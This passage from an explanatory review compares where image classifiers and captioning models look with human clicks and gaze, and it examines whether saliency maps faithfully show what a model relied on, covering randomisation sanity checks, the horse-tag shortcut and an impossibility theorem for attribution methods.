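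Nobody can test a cue in every setting, so any conclusion that it is valid is provisional. Success in a second hospital is weaker evidence if both hospitals use the same equipment, because a cue produced by that equipment would work in both. An explanation of why a cue works gives more confidence. For example, pneumonia has an obvious reason to alter how the lungs look on an X-ray, but there is no obvious reason for it to alter the letter beside the shoulder.

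The same reasoning applies when a model answers correctly without an image. Some of the evidence it uses is legitimate. A medical question may describe a patient's age, history and symptoms, which a doctor would consider before looking at the scan. Patterns in how test writers phrase wrong options are a shortcut, because a doctor diagnosing a real patient is not given a list of options. Even the legitimate evidence cannot replace the image. If two patients have the same age, history and symptoms but only one has a tumour on the scan, a model that relies only on the text must give the same answer for both and will be wrong about one of them.

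## Do accurate models rely on the same parts of an image as people?

Maps computed from accurate models usually overlap only partly with the parts of an image that people click on or look at. In 2022, researchers reported that the overlap had shrunk as image classifiers became more accurate, and a larger comparison in 2025 again found that it fell among the most accurate models. The amount of overlap depends heavily on the kind of map, how the researchers recorded people's choices, and the formula used to score the match, and some combinations of these give close agreement.

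### Scoring the comparison

Comparing models with people requires human importance maps. Fel and colleagues took theirs from two games. In ClickMe, a player marks parts of an image and a CNN guesses the object from them. Clicktionary is similar, but a second person guesses instead of a CNN. ClickMe covers 196,499 images and Clicktionary only 200, but Fel and colleagues consider the Clicktionary maps more reliable. ClickMe players might also learn to mark what helps a CNN instead of what helps a person.

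Other researchers use eye trackers to record where a viewer's eyes rest and for how long, then blur these points into a heatmap. A click is a deliberate judgement that a part matters, while gaze includes glances at places that turn out to be useless. People can also recognise things without looking directly at them.

The next step is to compute a map for the model and correlate it with the human map. Suppose a photograph of a horse has only five regions, ranked as follows:

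| Region | Rank in the human map | Rank in the model's map |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 1 | 2 |
| Body | 2 | 3 |
| Legs | 3 | 4 |
| Grass | 4 | 1 |
| Sky | 5 | 5 |

With $d$ for the difference between the two ranks of a region and $n$ for the number of regions, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{5 \times 24} = 0.4$$

The correlation is clearly positive even though the model relies most on the grass, because the other four regions rank in the same order in both maps. Agreement about which regions are unimportant also raises the score. The same is true of real maps, which have thousands of pixels.

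The last step is to average the correlations over all images and divide by the human ceiling. For ClickMe, the ceiling is 0.66, so a model with an average correlation of about 0.25 gets

$$\frac{0.25}{0.66} \approx 38\%$$

The 38% figure means that the correlation between the model's maps and the human maps is 38% of the correlation between maps from one half of the players and maps from the other half. It doesn't mean that the model uses 38% of the pixels that people use, or that it resembles people on 38% of the images.

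Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so even a map that is the same for every picture can score well. Fel and colleagues tested this by averaging all the ClickMe maps into one, which is brightest near the centre, and scoring it against the map for each image. Only 42 of their 84 models scored higher than the averaged map.

### Accuracy and alignment in 84 models

The 84 models included 50 CNNs trained only on ImageNet, ten vision transformers, and models trained on extra data, without labels, or to resist manipulated images. Fel and colleagues used plain gradient maps for all of them because they work on every design without special settings. DenseNet121, a CNN, had the highest alignment, at 38%. Among models more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate model, ConvNext, labelled 85.8% of the test images correctly but was only 22% aligned.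 BagNet, the model that classifies small patches separately, was also 22% aligned, with an accuracy of 63%.

In the pictures, people mostly chose parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while the models' maps included more of the surroundings. The numbers may reflect this difference.

Fel and colleagues describe this pattern as a trade-off, and they draw its boundary through the models that no other model beats on both accuracy and alignment. Such a boundary always slopes downward unless one model is best at both, so only the size of the drop is informative, and a drop from 38% to 22% is large. The drop doesn't show that accuracy itself lowers alignment, because the more accurate models also tend to be newer and to differ in design and training. Accuracy and alignment can rise together, as they did when the same team trained models on ClickMe maps with a method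 called the neural harmonizer. Fel and colleagues also point out that many ImageNet labels are wrong or debatable, so some of the recent gains in accuracy may come from shortcuts.

Gradient maps are speckled, while clicks form smooth blobs, so part of the low alignment might be due to resolution. Fel and colleagues repeated the analysis with maps reduced by factors of 4 and 16, and the trade-off remained. Resolution therefore doesn't explain the trade-off, although it may still affect the level of the scores. The average ClickMe map is smooth, which gives it an advantage over a speckled map that marks roughly the right area.

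The choice of map method matters more. An ordinary ViT scored 28.7% with gradient maps. When Fel and colleagues used attention rollout on a ViT, its maps correlated with the ClickMe maps at 0.393. That is about 60% of the ceiling if 0.393 is a raw correlation, or 39% if they had already divided by the ceiling. Either way, the score is higher, even though changing the map method doesn't change the model's answers. An alignment score always depends on both the model and the map method, so a low score can come from either.

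One of their experiments avoids this problem because it needs no map of the model. The 199 participants and the models saw only some of the pixels that Clicktionary players had chosen, and judged whether the picture showed an animal. The pictures were grey and showed five kinds of animal and five kinds of vehicle against a scrambled background. People had 550 milliseconds to look and press a key. For each observer, the researchers plotted a curve of accuracy against the share of important pixels visible, adjusted for that observer's accuracy on complete pictures. Two observers with the same curve need the same amount of the important evidence to decide.

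The more accurate models again resembled people less. A standard ViT, for example, needed more of the important pixels than people did to perform at a comparable level. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between maps, because the experimenters changed the image and measured the answers. However, grey fragments on a scrambled background are unlike the photographs in the models' training data, and some models may do worse on them than others for reasons unrelated to which parts of an image they use.

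The BagNet model had the most human-like curve, but it cannot take into account how an object's parts are arranged. People rely on that arrangement, so two observers can have similar curves and still recognise objects in different ways. The curve measures how much of the chosen evidence an observer needs, but gives little information about which properties of that evidence the observer uses.

The results for individual models also depended on the test. Across the ordinary models, alignment with ClickMe correlated with alignment with Clicktionary at 0.77 and with alignment in the timed task at 0.51. The correlation between Clicktionary and the timed task was 0.21, which was not statistically significant, even though the timed task used Clicktionary's maps to reveal the pixels. A model can therefore score well on locating the important parts of an image but badly on how it uses them.

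### The turning point in later models

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared several hundred classifiers from a public library covering a decade of computer vision. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the 2022 study, and they used ClickMe again, so this is a larger test by the same group, not an independent replication. They measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet that accepts several correct labels per picture and on which five people had spent a year being tested. By that measure, 111 models were within the range of human accuracy and four were above it.

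Alignment with ClickMe rose with accuracy up to a turning point and then dropped steeply. The model at the turning point was a ResNet50 with adversarial training, which uses images deliberately altered to fool the model. Training data and training method helped to predict alignment among the less accurate models but not among the more accurate ones.

The best-aligned model is therefore not the DenseNet121 of 2022, and it scores higher, at about 50%. Linsley and colleagues tested a different set of models and used smoothed gradients, which average the maps from several noisy copies of an image to remove some of the speckle. They also describe the 50% as a share of the variance in the human maps. Taken literally, that would imply a correlation of about 0.71, which is higher than the 0.66 between the maps from two halves of the ClickMe players. The figure is probably a percentage of the ceiling,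 like the 38%, but the two studies still used different models and maps, so their scores can't show that alignment improved.

Adversarial training further complicates the comparison. It makes a model less sensitive to certain small changes in pixels, and a gradient map measures sensitivity to small changes. The training could therefore make the map look more like a human one partly by reducing noise in the gradients, even if the model's use of large regions changed little.

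Linsley and colleagues also found that as models became more accurate, they first got better and then worse at predicting brain activity. Researchers usually test this by recording neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, while the monkey looks at pictures. They then fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from the activity of units in the model, and check the predictions on new pictures. The predictions were best for models with about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, which explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. In a second set of recordings, EVA-02, a model from 2023 with better than human accuracy, predicted the neurons' responses no better than a small CNN from 2019.

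The two declines are consistent, since a model that uses different parts of an image would probably develop different internal responses. But neither result proves the other, because two models could use the same region and represent it differently, and the neural score doesn't use a heatmap of the parts of the image the model relies on.

*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), a study from York University in Canada, found another difference by reversing the usual test, which uses a model's units to predict recorded neurons. The models predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the models' units much less well. Between monkeys, prediction worked equally well in both directions. Some of the models' units matched the neurons and were relevant to behaviour, while others had no such counterpart. The test used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic pictures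 of ten kinds of object, plus 300 stylised versions of the same objects, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *ШІ виявився не таким схожим на людський мозок, як вважали вчені* (2026). The result concerns what happens inside the models and doesn't identify the parts of an image they use, but it shows that a model can score well on the usual test despite a large mismatch with the neurons.

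### Gaze and the design of captioning models

While the models in these studies only label images, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, studied models that write captions. In these models, an encoder processes the image and a decoder writes the caption word by word. The researchers trained four models on the same data with the same settings, pairing each of two encoders (a CNN and a ViT) with each of two decoders (a Transformer and an LSTM, an older design that processes text one step at a time). At each word, the decoder assigns attention weights to 196 patches of the image, and the researchers averaged these weights over the caption to make an attention map.

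They compared the maps with the gaze of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. In the Describe task, 22 people described the scene. In the Social task, the other 27 chose a person in the picture and said what that person was paying attention to. The models performed the same two tasks.

For each participant and picture, Christian and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the model's map and that person's gaze. They then divided the average by the average correlation between two people. They also repeated the analysis after statistically removing the general tendency to look at the centre:

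| | Social | Describe | Social, centre removed | Describe, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with LSTM | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| ViT with LSTM | 81% | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| CNN with Transformer | 74% | 60% | 54% | 48% |
| ViT with Transformer | 57% | 47% | 52% | 36% |
| Average gaze on other pictures | 74% | 94% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Outlines of the people shown | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |

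The decoder accounted for 43% of the variation in alignment, compared with 9% for the encoder. The two LSTM models reached 81–89% of the ceiling, and the two Transformer models reached 47–74%.

The high scores of the LSTM models are less impressive when compared with simple baselines. In the Describe task, the average gaze on other pictures scored higher than any of the four models, without using the picture at all. In the Social task, a map that marked every person in the photograph also scored higher. After the correction for the centre, all four models scored lower but remained aligned with gaze, so their maps do contain information about the particular picture.

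The best-aligned maps were also nearly uniform. Christian and colleagues measured how widely each map spread its weight, as an effective number of patches out of 196. Human gaze covered the equivalent of 18 patches in the Social task and 26 in the Describe task. The LSTM models spread their attention over about 195 patches, and the Transformer models over 91 to 148.

An almost uniform map can score 89% because a rank correlation uses only the order of the values. With equal weights, each patch would receive about 0.51%. If one patch gets 0.52% and another 0.50%, the first ranks higher, just as it would with weights of 50% and 1%. The LSTM models rank the patches in an order fairly similar to people's, but give them all nearly equal weight. Christian and colleagues suggest that diffuse maps have another advantage, because people first have to explore a new picture to find what is worth describing,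 and a map that covers nearly everything also covers those exploratory glances.

The LSTM models' maps also changed less with the task than people's did, while the Transformer models' maps changed more. For the same picture, the maps from the two tasks correlated at about 0.75 for the LSTM models, 0.66 for people and 0.35 for the Transformer models. A model can therefore score high on alignment but fail to reproduce two obvious features of human looking, which is concentrated and depends on what the task requires people to say.

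Christian and colleagues tested several other possible causes of their result. Blurring the maps raised every model's score by between 3.5 and 14.4 percentage points but left the order of the four models unchanged. With five other measures of similarity, each LSTM model still scored higher than the Transformer model with the same encoder. The choice of attention head was a greater concern, because each Transformer decoder has 32 heads with different maps. The researchers chose the head that best matched human gaze on some pictures and reported its score on others, so that a chance match would not inflate the result. This choice favoured the Transformer models, but they still scored lower than the LSTM models with the same encoders.

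Scoring a model by its best head also limits what the score can show. Molmo 7B-D, a much larger model trained by others, reached 86% in the Social task and 94% in the Describe task, but only with the best of its 784 heads. Some part of Molmo therefore computes weights resembling human gaze, but the caption may still depend mostly on other heads. Qwen3.5 9B, another large model, reached 76% and 66% with its best heads, so size alone doesn't predict the score.

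The percentages can't be compared with those for ClickMe, because the ceilings are different. Fel and colleagues got a ceiling of 0.66 by comparing the averages of two large groups of players, in which many individual differences cancel out. Christian and colleagues compared single viewers, who agreed at only 0.272 in the Social task and 0.248 in the Describe task. The CNN with the LSTM had a raw correlation of 0.243 with people's gaze in the Social task, which is 89% of the ceiling. DenseNet121 had a similar raw correlation with people's clicks, about 0.25, but this is only 38% of the ClickMe ceiling.

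A ceiling taken from pairs of single viewers is also too low to be a true maximum. Assume that each viewer's map consists of a pattern shared by everyone plus independent personal variation. If two viewers correlate at $r$, the shared pattern correlates with each of them at

$$\sqrt{r} = \sqrt{0.272} \approx 0.52$$

A model that reproduced the shared pattern perfectly would then score about 190% of the ceiling. On this estimate, the best model's score of 0.243 is about 47% of the highest possible score. The estimate is rough because the calculation is exact for ordinary correlations but not for averaged rank correlations. Still, it shows that a score at 89% of the ceiling should not be read as nearly human.

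Christian and colleagues acknowledge that their Transformer decoders were larger and deeper than their LSTM decoders, so the difference between them may come partly from size. The study also compares designs rather than levels of accuracy, so it neither supports nor contradicts the trade-off among classifiers. When the researchers used the same maps to predict human brain activity, the choice of encoder mattered but the choice of decoder had no overall effect, so a design that matches where people look may not be the best at predicting their brain activity.

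### Birds, chest X-rays and faces

In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of classifier with human gaze on three tasks: identifying 200 bird species; sorting chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia and heart failure; and recognising emotions in faces. The classifiers were a CNN (ResNet-50), a ViT and Vision Mamba, which processes the patches of an image as a sequence and carries information along it in a running internal state. They also tested a ViT with a "frozen" backbone, meaning that they adjusted little more than its final layer to the new task.

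The table gives each model's accuracy, followed by the ordinary correlation between its maps and human gaze on the test images:

| | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 84.5%, 0.74 | 78.5%, 0.15 | 96.3%, 0.68 |
| ViT | 87.6%, 0.60 | 81.3%, 0.16 | 97.9%, 0.46 |
| Frozen ViT | 83.7%, 0.57 | 73.8%, −0.04 | 70.2%, 0.28 |
| Vision Mamba | 84.3%, 0.13 | 63.6%, −0.01 | 97.2%, −0.11 |

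The models' accuracy had no simple relation to their alignment with human gaze. On birds and faces, the ViT was the most accurate model, but the CNN's maps were closer to gaze. Vision Mamba recognised emotions slightly better than the CNN, but its maps did not correlate positively with gaze. On all three tasks, however, the ordinary ViT was more accurate than the frozen one, and its maps correlated better with gaze.

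Stefani and colleagues used Grad-CAM and two related methods to make maps for the CNN, but for the other designs they used methods that trace the score backwards through the layers. A difference between the CNN and the ViT may therefore come from the map methods. Changing only the method changed the CNN's results on the X-rays. Its maps correlated with gaze at 0.15 with Grad-CAM and at 0.35 with Score-CAM, which weights each feature map by the model's score when only the areas that map marks are visible.

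The measure of similarity mattered as well. Besides the correlation, the researchers used two measures of how much two maps overlap. One is the Jensen–Shannon similarity. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two maps, each scaled to sum to one, and $M$ is their average, it is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum P\log_2\frac{P}{M} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum Q\log_2\frac{Q}{M}$$

The overlap score equals 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no overlap. On the X-rays, the frozen ViT scored 0.65 and the more accurate ordinary ViT 0.48, but the ordinary ViT scored higher by correlation. Stefani and colleagues take the overlap scores as a sign that freezing a model can bring its maps closer to human gaze while lowering its accuracy, but the correlations don't support that conclusion.

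Vision Mamba had the highest overlap on the X-rays, 0.82, but a correlation of about zero. Stefani and colleagues say its maps mark the right region with the wrong intensities, but a high overlap is weak evidence that the region is right. If a radiologist's gaze covered 60% of an X-ray evenly, a uniform map would score 0.76. The near-zero correlation means the radiologist was no more likely to have looked at the brighter parts of the model's map than at the darker parts.

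The study has no human ceiling, a measure of how closely people agree with one another, so it's unclear how high a correlation could have been. For the X-rays, one couldn't be calculated because all the gaze data came from a single radiologist. Another radiologist might look at the same films in a different order or for different lengths of time and still reach the same diagnoses.

A mismatch with human gaze need not be a defect in the model. When shown faces, people looked mostly at the nose and the area around the eyes, while the CNN's maps emphasised the mouth and cheeks. The mouth is good evidence of whether someone is smiling. The 20 viewers also had no task and simply looked at each face for three seconds, so their gaze doesn't show which parts they would need to name the emotion. Similarly, in the sports court example from *GLIMPSE*, the lines on the ground may identify the sport as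 well as the players do. In both examples, more than one part of the image may be enough to give the answer, and a person and a model could rely on different parts. A low alignment score would then be accurate, but it wouldn't be evidence of an error or a shortcut.

### Evidence of closer agreement

*Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports the most favourable result for the models. It uses unusually detailed human data on 25 images, from six measures. Some participants rated how recognisable small patches were. Others judged whether a dot on the picture had moved, or reproduced its position from memory. The other three measures were existing gaze data from people viewing freely, searching for an object or looking for whatever stood out.

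Correlations between the six kinds of human map ranged from 0.14 to 0.86. Gaze maps from different tasks were similar, but the memory maps had little in common with them. The parts that people use therefore depend on how they are measured, and a model can match one human measure but not another. Langlois and colleagues combined the six maps for each picture into one that captured as much of their shared variation as possible.

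The best model map correlated with this shared map at 0.71. It came from applying smoothed guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, to AlexNet, the oldest and simplest network the researchers tested. They had blurred each kind of map by the amount that gave the best match, which could have inflated the result. But when they chose the blur on half of the images and tested it on the other half, the best correlation was still 0.72.

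The contrast with the 38% of DenseNet121 is smaller than it seems. Langlois and colleagues reported the raw correlation for the best of many combinations of network and map method, on only 25 images and after choosing a suitable blur. Other combinations scored as low as about zero. The map method affected the apparent resemblance to people more than the network did. It explained 35.9% of the variation in the scores, compared with 25.3% for the network's architecture and 1.5% for the training images. Maps from guided backpropagation averaged 0.51 and those from the Grad-CAM family 0.27. Guided backpropagation's higher score is doubtful evidence of resemblance, because its maps have changed little in some sanity checks that replace a network's learned weights with random ones. A standard formula for predicting where people look, which uses no trained network, also did about as well as the best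 network maps, so part of the agreement may only reflect contrast and edges in the images.

Besides measuring correlations, Langlois and colleagues darkened each picture except where a model's map was bright, showed it to people for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to choose the words that described it. People did better when the map belonged to that picture than when it came from another one, and the AlexNet maps that had matched the human data best helped them most. The researchers then darkened pictures according to the human maps and gave them to the networks. The networks were more likely to keep their original answer when the human map belonged to the picture.

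These experiments show that people can use the information in regions highlighted for networks, and that networks can use the information in regions important to people, which a correlation alone cannot show. The test is easy to pass, though, because the map used for comparison comes from another picture and will often hide the object altogether. A network that can recognise a dog from its face when little else is visible may still rely on the background when it sees the whole photograph.

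In the same study, attention mechanisms built into networks and trained with them gave less human-like maps than guided backpropagation, with an average correlation of 0.38. According to Christian and colleagues, earlier research by Lai and colleagues (2021) also found that built-in attention in vision models selects different regions from people. They also cite a 2025 eye-tracking study in which the attention of vision transformers resembled human gaze after training without labels, but not when the same architecture was trained to classify labelled images. How a model is trained, and not only its accuracy or architecture, seems to affect how closely its attention matches people's.

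A different line of research ignores maps and asks whether models and people make mistakes on the same images. Two observers who are both usually right will agree often by chance, so researchers correct for this. If $c$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_0$ is the share expected if their errors were independent, the error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

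Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree by chance on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the images. If they agree on 84%, the consistency is 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same images.

According to Linsley and colleagues, who cite studies by Geirhos and others from 2020 and 2021, the errors of more accurate models have become more like human errors. The ClickMe scores show the opposite trend, but both can be true. A person and a model may both fail on an image because the object is tiny, dark or half hidden, even if they use different parts of clearer images. They may also both recognize a cow, the person by its head and the model by the grass. Similar errors are therefore good evidence that a person and a model find the same images difficult, but much weaker evidence that they rely on the same parts of an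 image.

Which designs seem most human-like can depend on the test. Christian and colleagues note that vision transformers have matched human errors better than CNNs in object recognition tests, but in their own captioning experiment, the CNN encoders gave maps closer to human gaze.

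## Does a saliency map show what the model relied on?

A saliency map sometimes shows what the model relied on. In the best-known case, researchers used heatmaps to discover that a classifier was recognising horses by a copyright tag, and they confirmed this by editing the pictures. But some other maps hardly changed when researchers replaced everything a model had learned with random numbers. A map therefore needs a separate check before it can be used as evidence of what a model relied on.

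### The tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines two classifiers that did very well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small patches of an image.

They made their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts from the model's score $f(x)$ and works backwards through the layers, dividing the score among the units that contributed to it until every pixel $p$ has a share $R_p$. The shares add up to the score:

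$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

For some horse pictures, the neural network's maps marked the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps marked the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the benchmark's organisers and participants overlooked these tags for many years, although a heatmap of a single picture can be enough to expose them.

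Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly lowered the Fisher vector model's "horse" score but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits showed that the Fisher vector model's output depended on the tag. The saliency map helped by showing the researchers where to edit, which they might never have guessed without it.

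The neural network had a shortcut too, but people who looked through its heatmaps for all 20 categories missed it. The researchers found it with a procedure called SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. One group of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted the strips that software had added at the edges to make the photographs square. In aeroplane photographs, these strips were mostly plain blue, like the sky. Changing how the software filled them strongly affected the network's output.

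Both shortcuts were easy to recognise once someone noticed them, because they were away from the object. If the Fisher vector model had relied on the texture of a horse's coat, its map would have highlighted the horse and raised no suspicion.

### Randomising the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold everything it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this fact to test saliency methods. If random numbers replace the weights, the model can no longer recognise anything, and a map that depends on what the model had learned should change. Their main test has four steps:

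1. Draw a map for the trained model.
2. Randomise the layer nearest the output and draw the map again.
3. Continue down through the network until no learned weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

For Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, they did this in 17 stages. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others intact, and they tested smaller networks on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing.

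Another of their tests randomises the training labels instead. Their network memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but such a network does no better than chance on new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, they can't explain how the contents of an image relate to its label.

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
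|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | The map hardly changes |
| Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two previous maps | The map hardly changes |
| Gradient × input and integrated gradients | The map looks similar, but the signs of its values change |

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, and guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. The mixed result in the last row comes from a multiplication. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, and blends it gradually into the real image $x$. For each pixel $j$, it averages the gradient of the score $S$ along the way and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images at that pixel:

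$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + t\,(x - x')\bigr)\,dt$$

In the earlier cow-and-grass example, the plain gradient assigned 0 to the grass. Integrated gradients assigns 5 to the grass and 0.1 to the cow, which is exactly how much the score drops when each is removed.

However, with a black baseline, the difference $x_j-x'_j$ is zero for every black pixel, so the map is zero there whatever the model has learned. A white digit on a black background therefore remains visible in the map even when the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues found that the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, while the correlation between the absolute values remained much higher. Someone looking at a map without signs could mistake an untrained network's map for a real explanation. When *Investigating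 sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the multiplication by $x_j-x'_j$, the integrated gradients maps did respond to the randomisation.

Maps from guided backpropagation look like crisp line drawings. Adebayo and colleagues found that they looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. A line drawing of a bird includes the beak and the eye, so a viewer can easily take it for an explanation of why the model answered "bird".

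This may also be why guided backpropagation gave the most human-like maps in the comparison by Langlois and colleagues. A method that traces an object's contours can match people's maps regardless of what the network has learned.

### Objections to the test

Later research casts doubt on the verdict against guided backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that the test images mostly contained a single object in the middle. If a picture shows only a digit on a black background, the correct map for a trained network marks the digit. An untrained network may also respond mainly to the digit, because nothing else is in the picture. The two maps would then be similar even if the method worked perfectly.

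They therefore designed tasks in which only part of the picture matters. In one task, each picture combined an object from one group of five categories with an object from another group, and the label always named the object from the first group. For example, the correct answer for an espresso beside a baboon was "espresso". Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso when applied to the trained network, which was about 77% accurate, but marked both objects when applied to an untrained network. So the method can respond to what a model has learned, although it hardly did so in the original test.

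Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the way the test measures change. A common measure is structural similarity, which compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch. One factor in its formula is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within the patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated random speckle, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero. The test counts low similarity as success, so a method that draws nothing but noise gets an excellent score. Plain gradient maps are speckled as well, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

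Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower layers unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no change to the layers above can make the output depend on the lake, so a faithful map must leave it dark both before and after the randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which carry information past a layer, even the output may change little, in which case a faithful map should change little too. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34 and found that its scores for the 1,000 categories still correlated significantly with the original ones.

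They then covered regions of the image with a blurred copy and checked whether the change in the model's score matched the map. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients. This ranking was nearly the reverse of the one from the randomisation test. That makes it hard to dismiss guided backpropagation entirely, though covering parts of an image also has problems.

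None of these critics disputes that a map must depend on the model it is supposed to explain. The randomisation test can expose a method that ignores the model, provided that the task and the measure of similarity are suitable. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong region. The reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still includes at least one randomisation check, along with a measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability. Stability matters because researchers have altered maps substantially while barely changing a model's accuracy.

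### An impossibility theorem

People usually look at a saliency map to predict how the model would behave, such as whether its score would fall if a region were darker. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that a large class of methods cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing.

The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values for all features add up to the difference between the model's score for the image and its average score over a set of baseline images. With $\phi_j$ for the value given to feature $j$, and $\mu$ for the distribution of baseline images, this means that

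$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\left[f(X)\right]$$

Linearity, as used here, applies to models that add up a separate contribution from each feature. For such a model, the method must give each feature the same value it would give if that feature's contribution were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages the effect of adding a feature over all the orders in which the features could be added.

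A model with only one feature is enough to see the problem. Let $b$ be the brightness of a region, from 0 to 1. The region has a brightness of 0.6 in the picture and 0 in the baseline. Consider three models:

- Model A has the score $5b$.
- Model B has the score $10b$ up to a brightness of 0.4, and $6-5b$ above it.
- Model C has the score $10b$ up to a brightness of 0.3, and stays at 3 above it.

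| | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Score at 0.7 | Value on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Model B | 0 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Model C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Completeness requires the value on the map to be $3-0=3$ for every model. But making the region slightly brighter raises model A's score, lowers model B's and leaves model C's unchanged, so the map cannot be used to predict how a model's score will respond.

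Reading the map differently would not help. Suppose someone who sees the value 3 concludes with probability $p$ that a brighter region would raise the score. This person is right about model A with probability $p$ and about model B with probability $1-p$. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the person ignored the map and guessed. The theorem extends this result to models with many features, where linearity prevents the other features from revealing the answer.

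The theorem has two main conditions. First, the class of possible models must include curves that bend like those of models B and C, and the class of neural networks easily does. If we knew instead that the model was a straight line, we could infer from a value of 3 that its slope was 5. Second, the baseline must extend beyond the small range the question is about, since otherwise the curve would have no room to bend unseen.

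Under these conditions, a complete and linear map alone cannot guarantee a correct answer about how the model behaves near the picture, including whether it relies on a spurious feature, if reliance is defined by how the output responds when the feature changes. The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't imply that every map from integrated gradients or SHAP is misleading. But in the researchers' experiments with image models, conclusions drawn from such maps were often about as accurate as random guesses.

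The gradient and Grad-CAM are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them. At a brightness of 0.6, the gradient is 5 for model A, −5 for model B and 0 for model C, which correctly predicts the effect of a tiny change. But the gradient can fail for large changes, as it did with the grass. Integrated gradients correctly gives the total change from black to 0.6 but does not show what happens near 0.6. Which map is right depends on the question, and once the question is precise, it is often simpler to answer it by running the model repeatedly on suitably altered inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Running each model at 0.5 and 0.7 would distinguish all three.

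### Regions that matter without containing a clue

Even a map that correctly marks a region the output depends on can be misread. Imagine a disease that makes the lungs look brighter on an X-ray. The exposure of the film also affects brightness, and it varies from patient to patient for reasons unrelated to the disease. Write $y$ for the effect of the disease and $d$ for the effect of the exposure:

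$$\text{lung} = y + d, \qquad \text{corner} = d, \qquad \text{score} = \text{lung} - \text{corner} = y$$

The corner of the film contains no information about the disease, but the model uses it to correct for the exposure. Brightening only the corner would lower the score, so a faithful saliency map should mark the corner.

Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many popular methods that give importance to suppressor variables, including the gradient, LRP, integrated gradients and SHAP. This is a fault if the map is meant to show where the signs of disease are, but not if it is meant to show what the output depends on. The corner makes this model more reliable when the exposure changes, but a doctor who saw the bright corner might suspect a shortcut like the letters on the COVID-19 X-rays. The map would look the same if the corner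 were a shortcut, and only a test under changed conditions could tell the two cases apart.

### Equally good models with different maps

Researchers sometimes train a model to predict human judgements and, if it succeeds, examine its saliency maps in the hope of finding the cues people used. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, tested whether this works for judgements of how authentic a picture looks.

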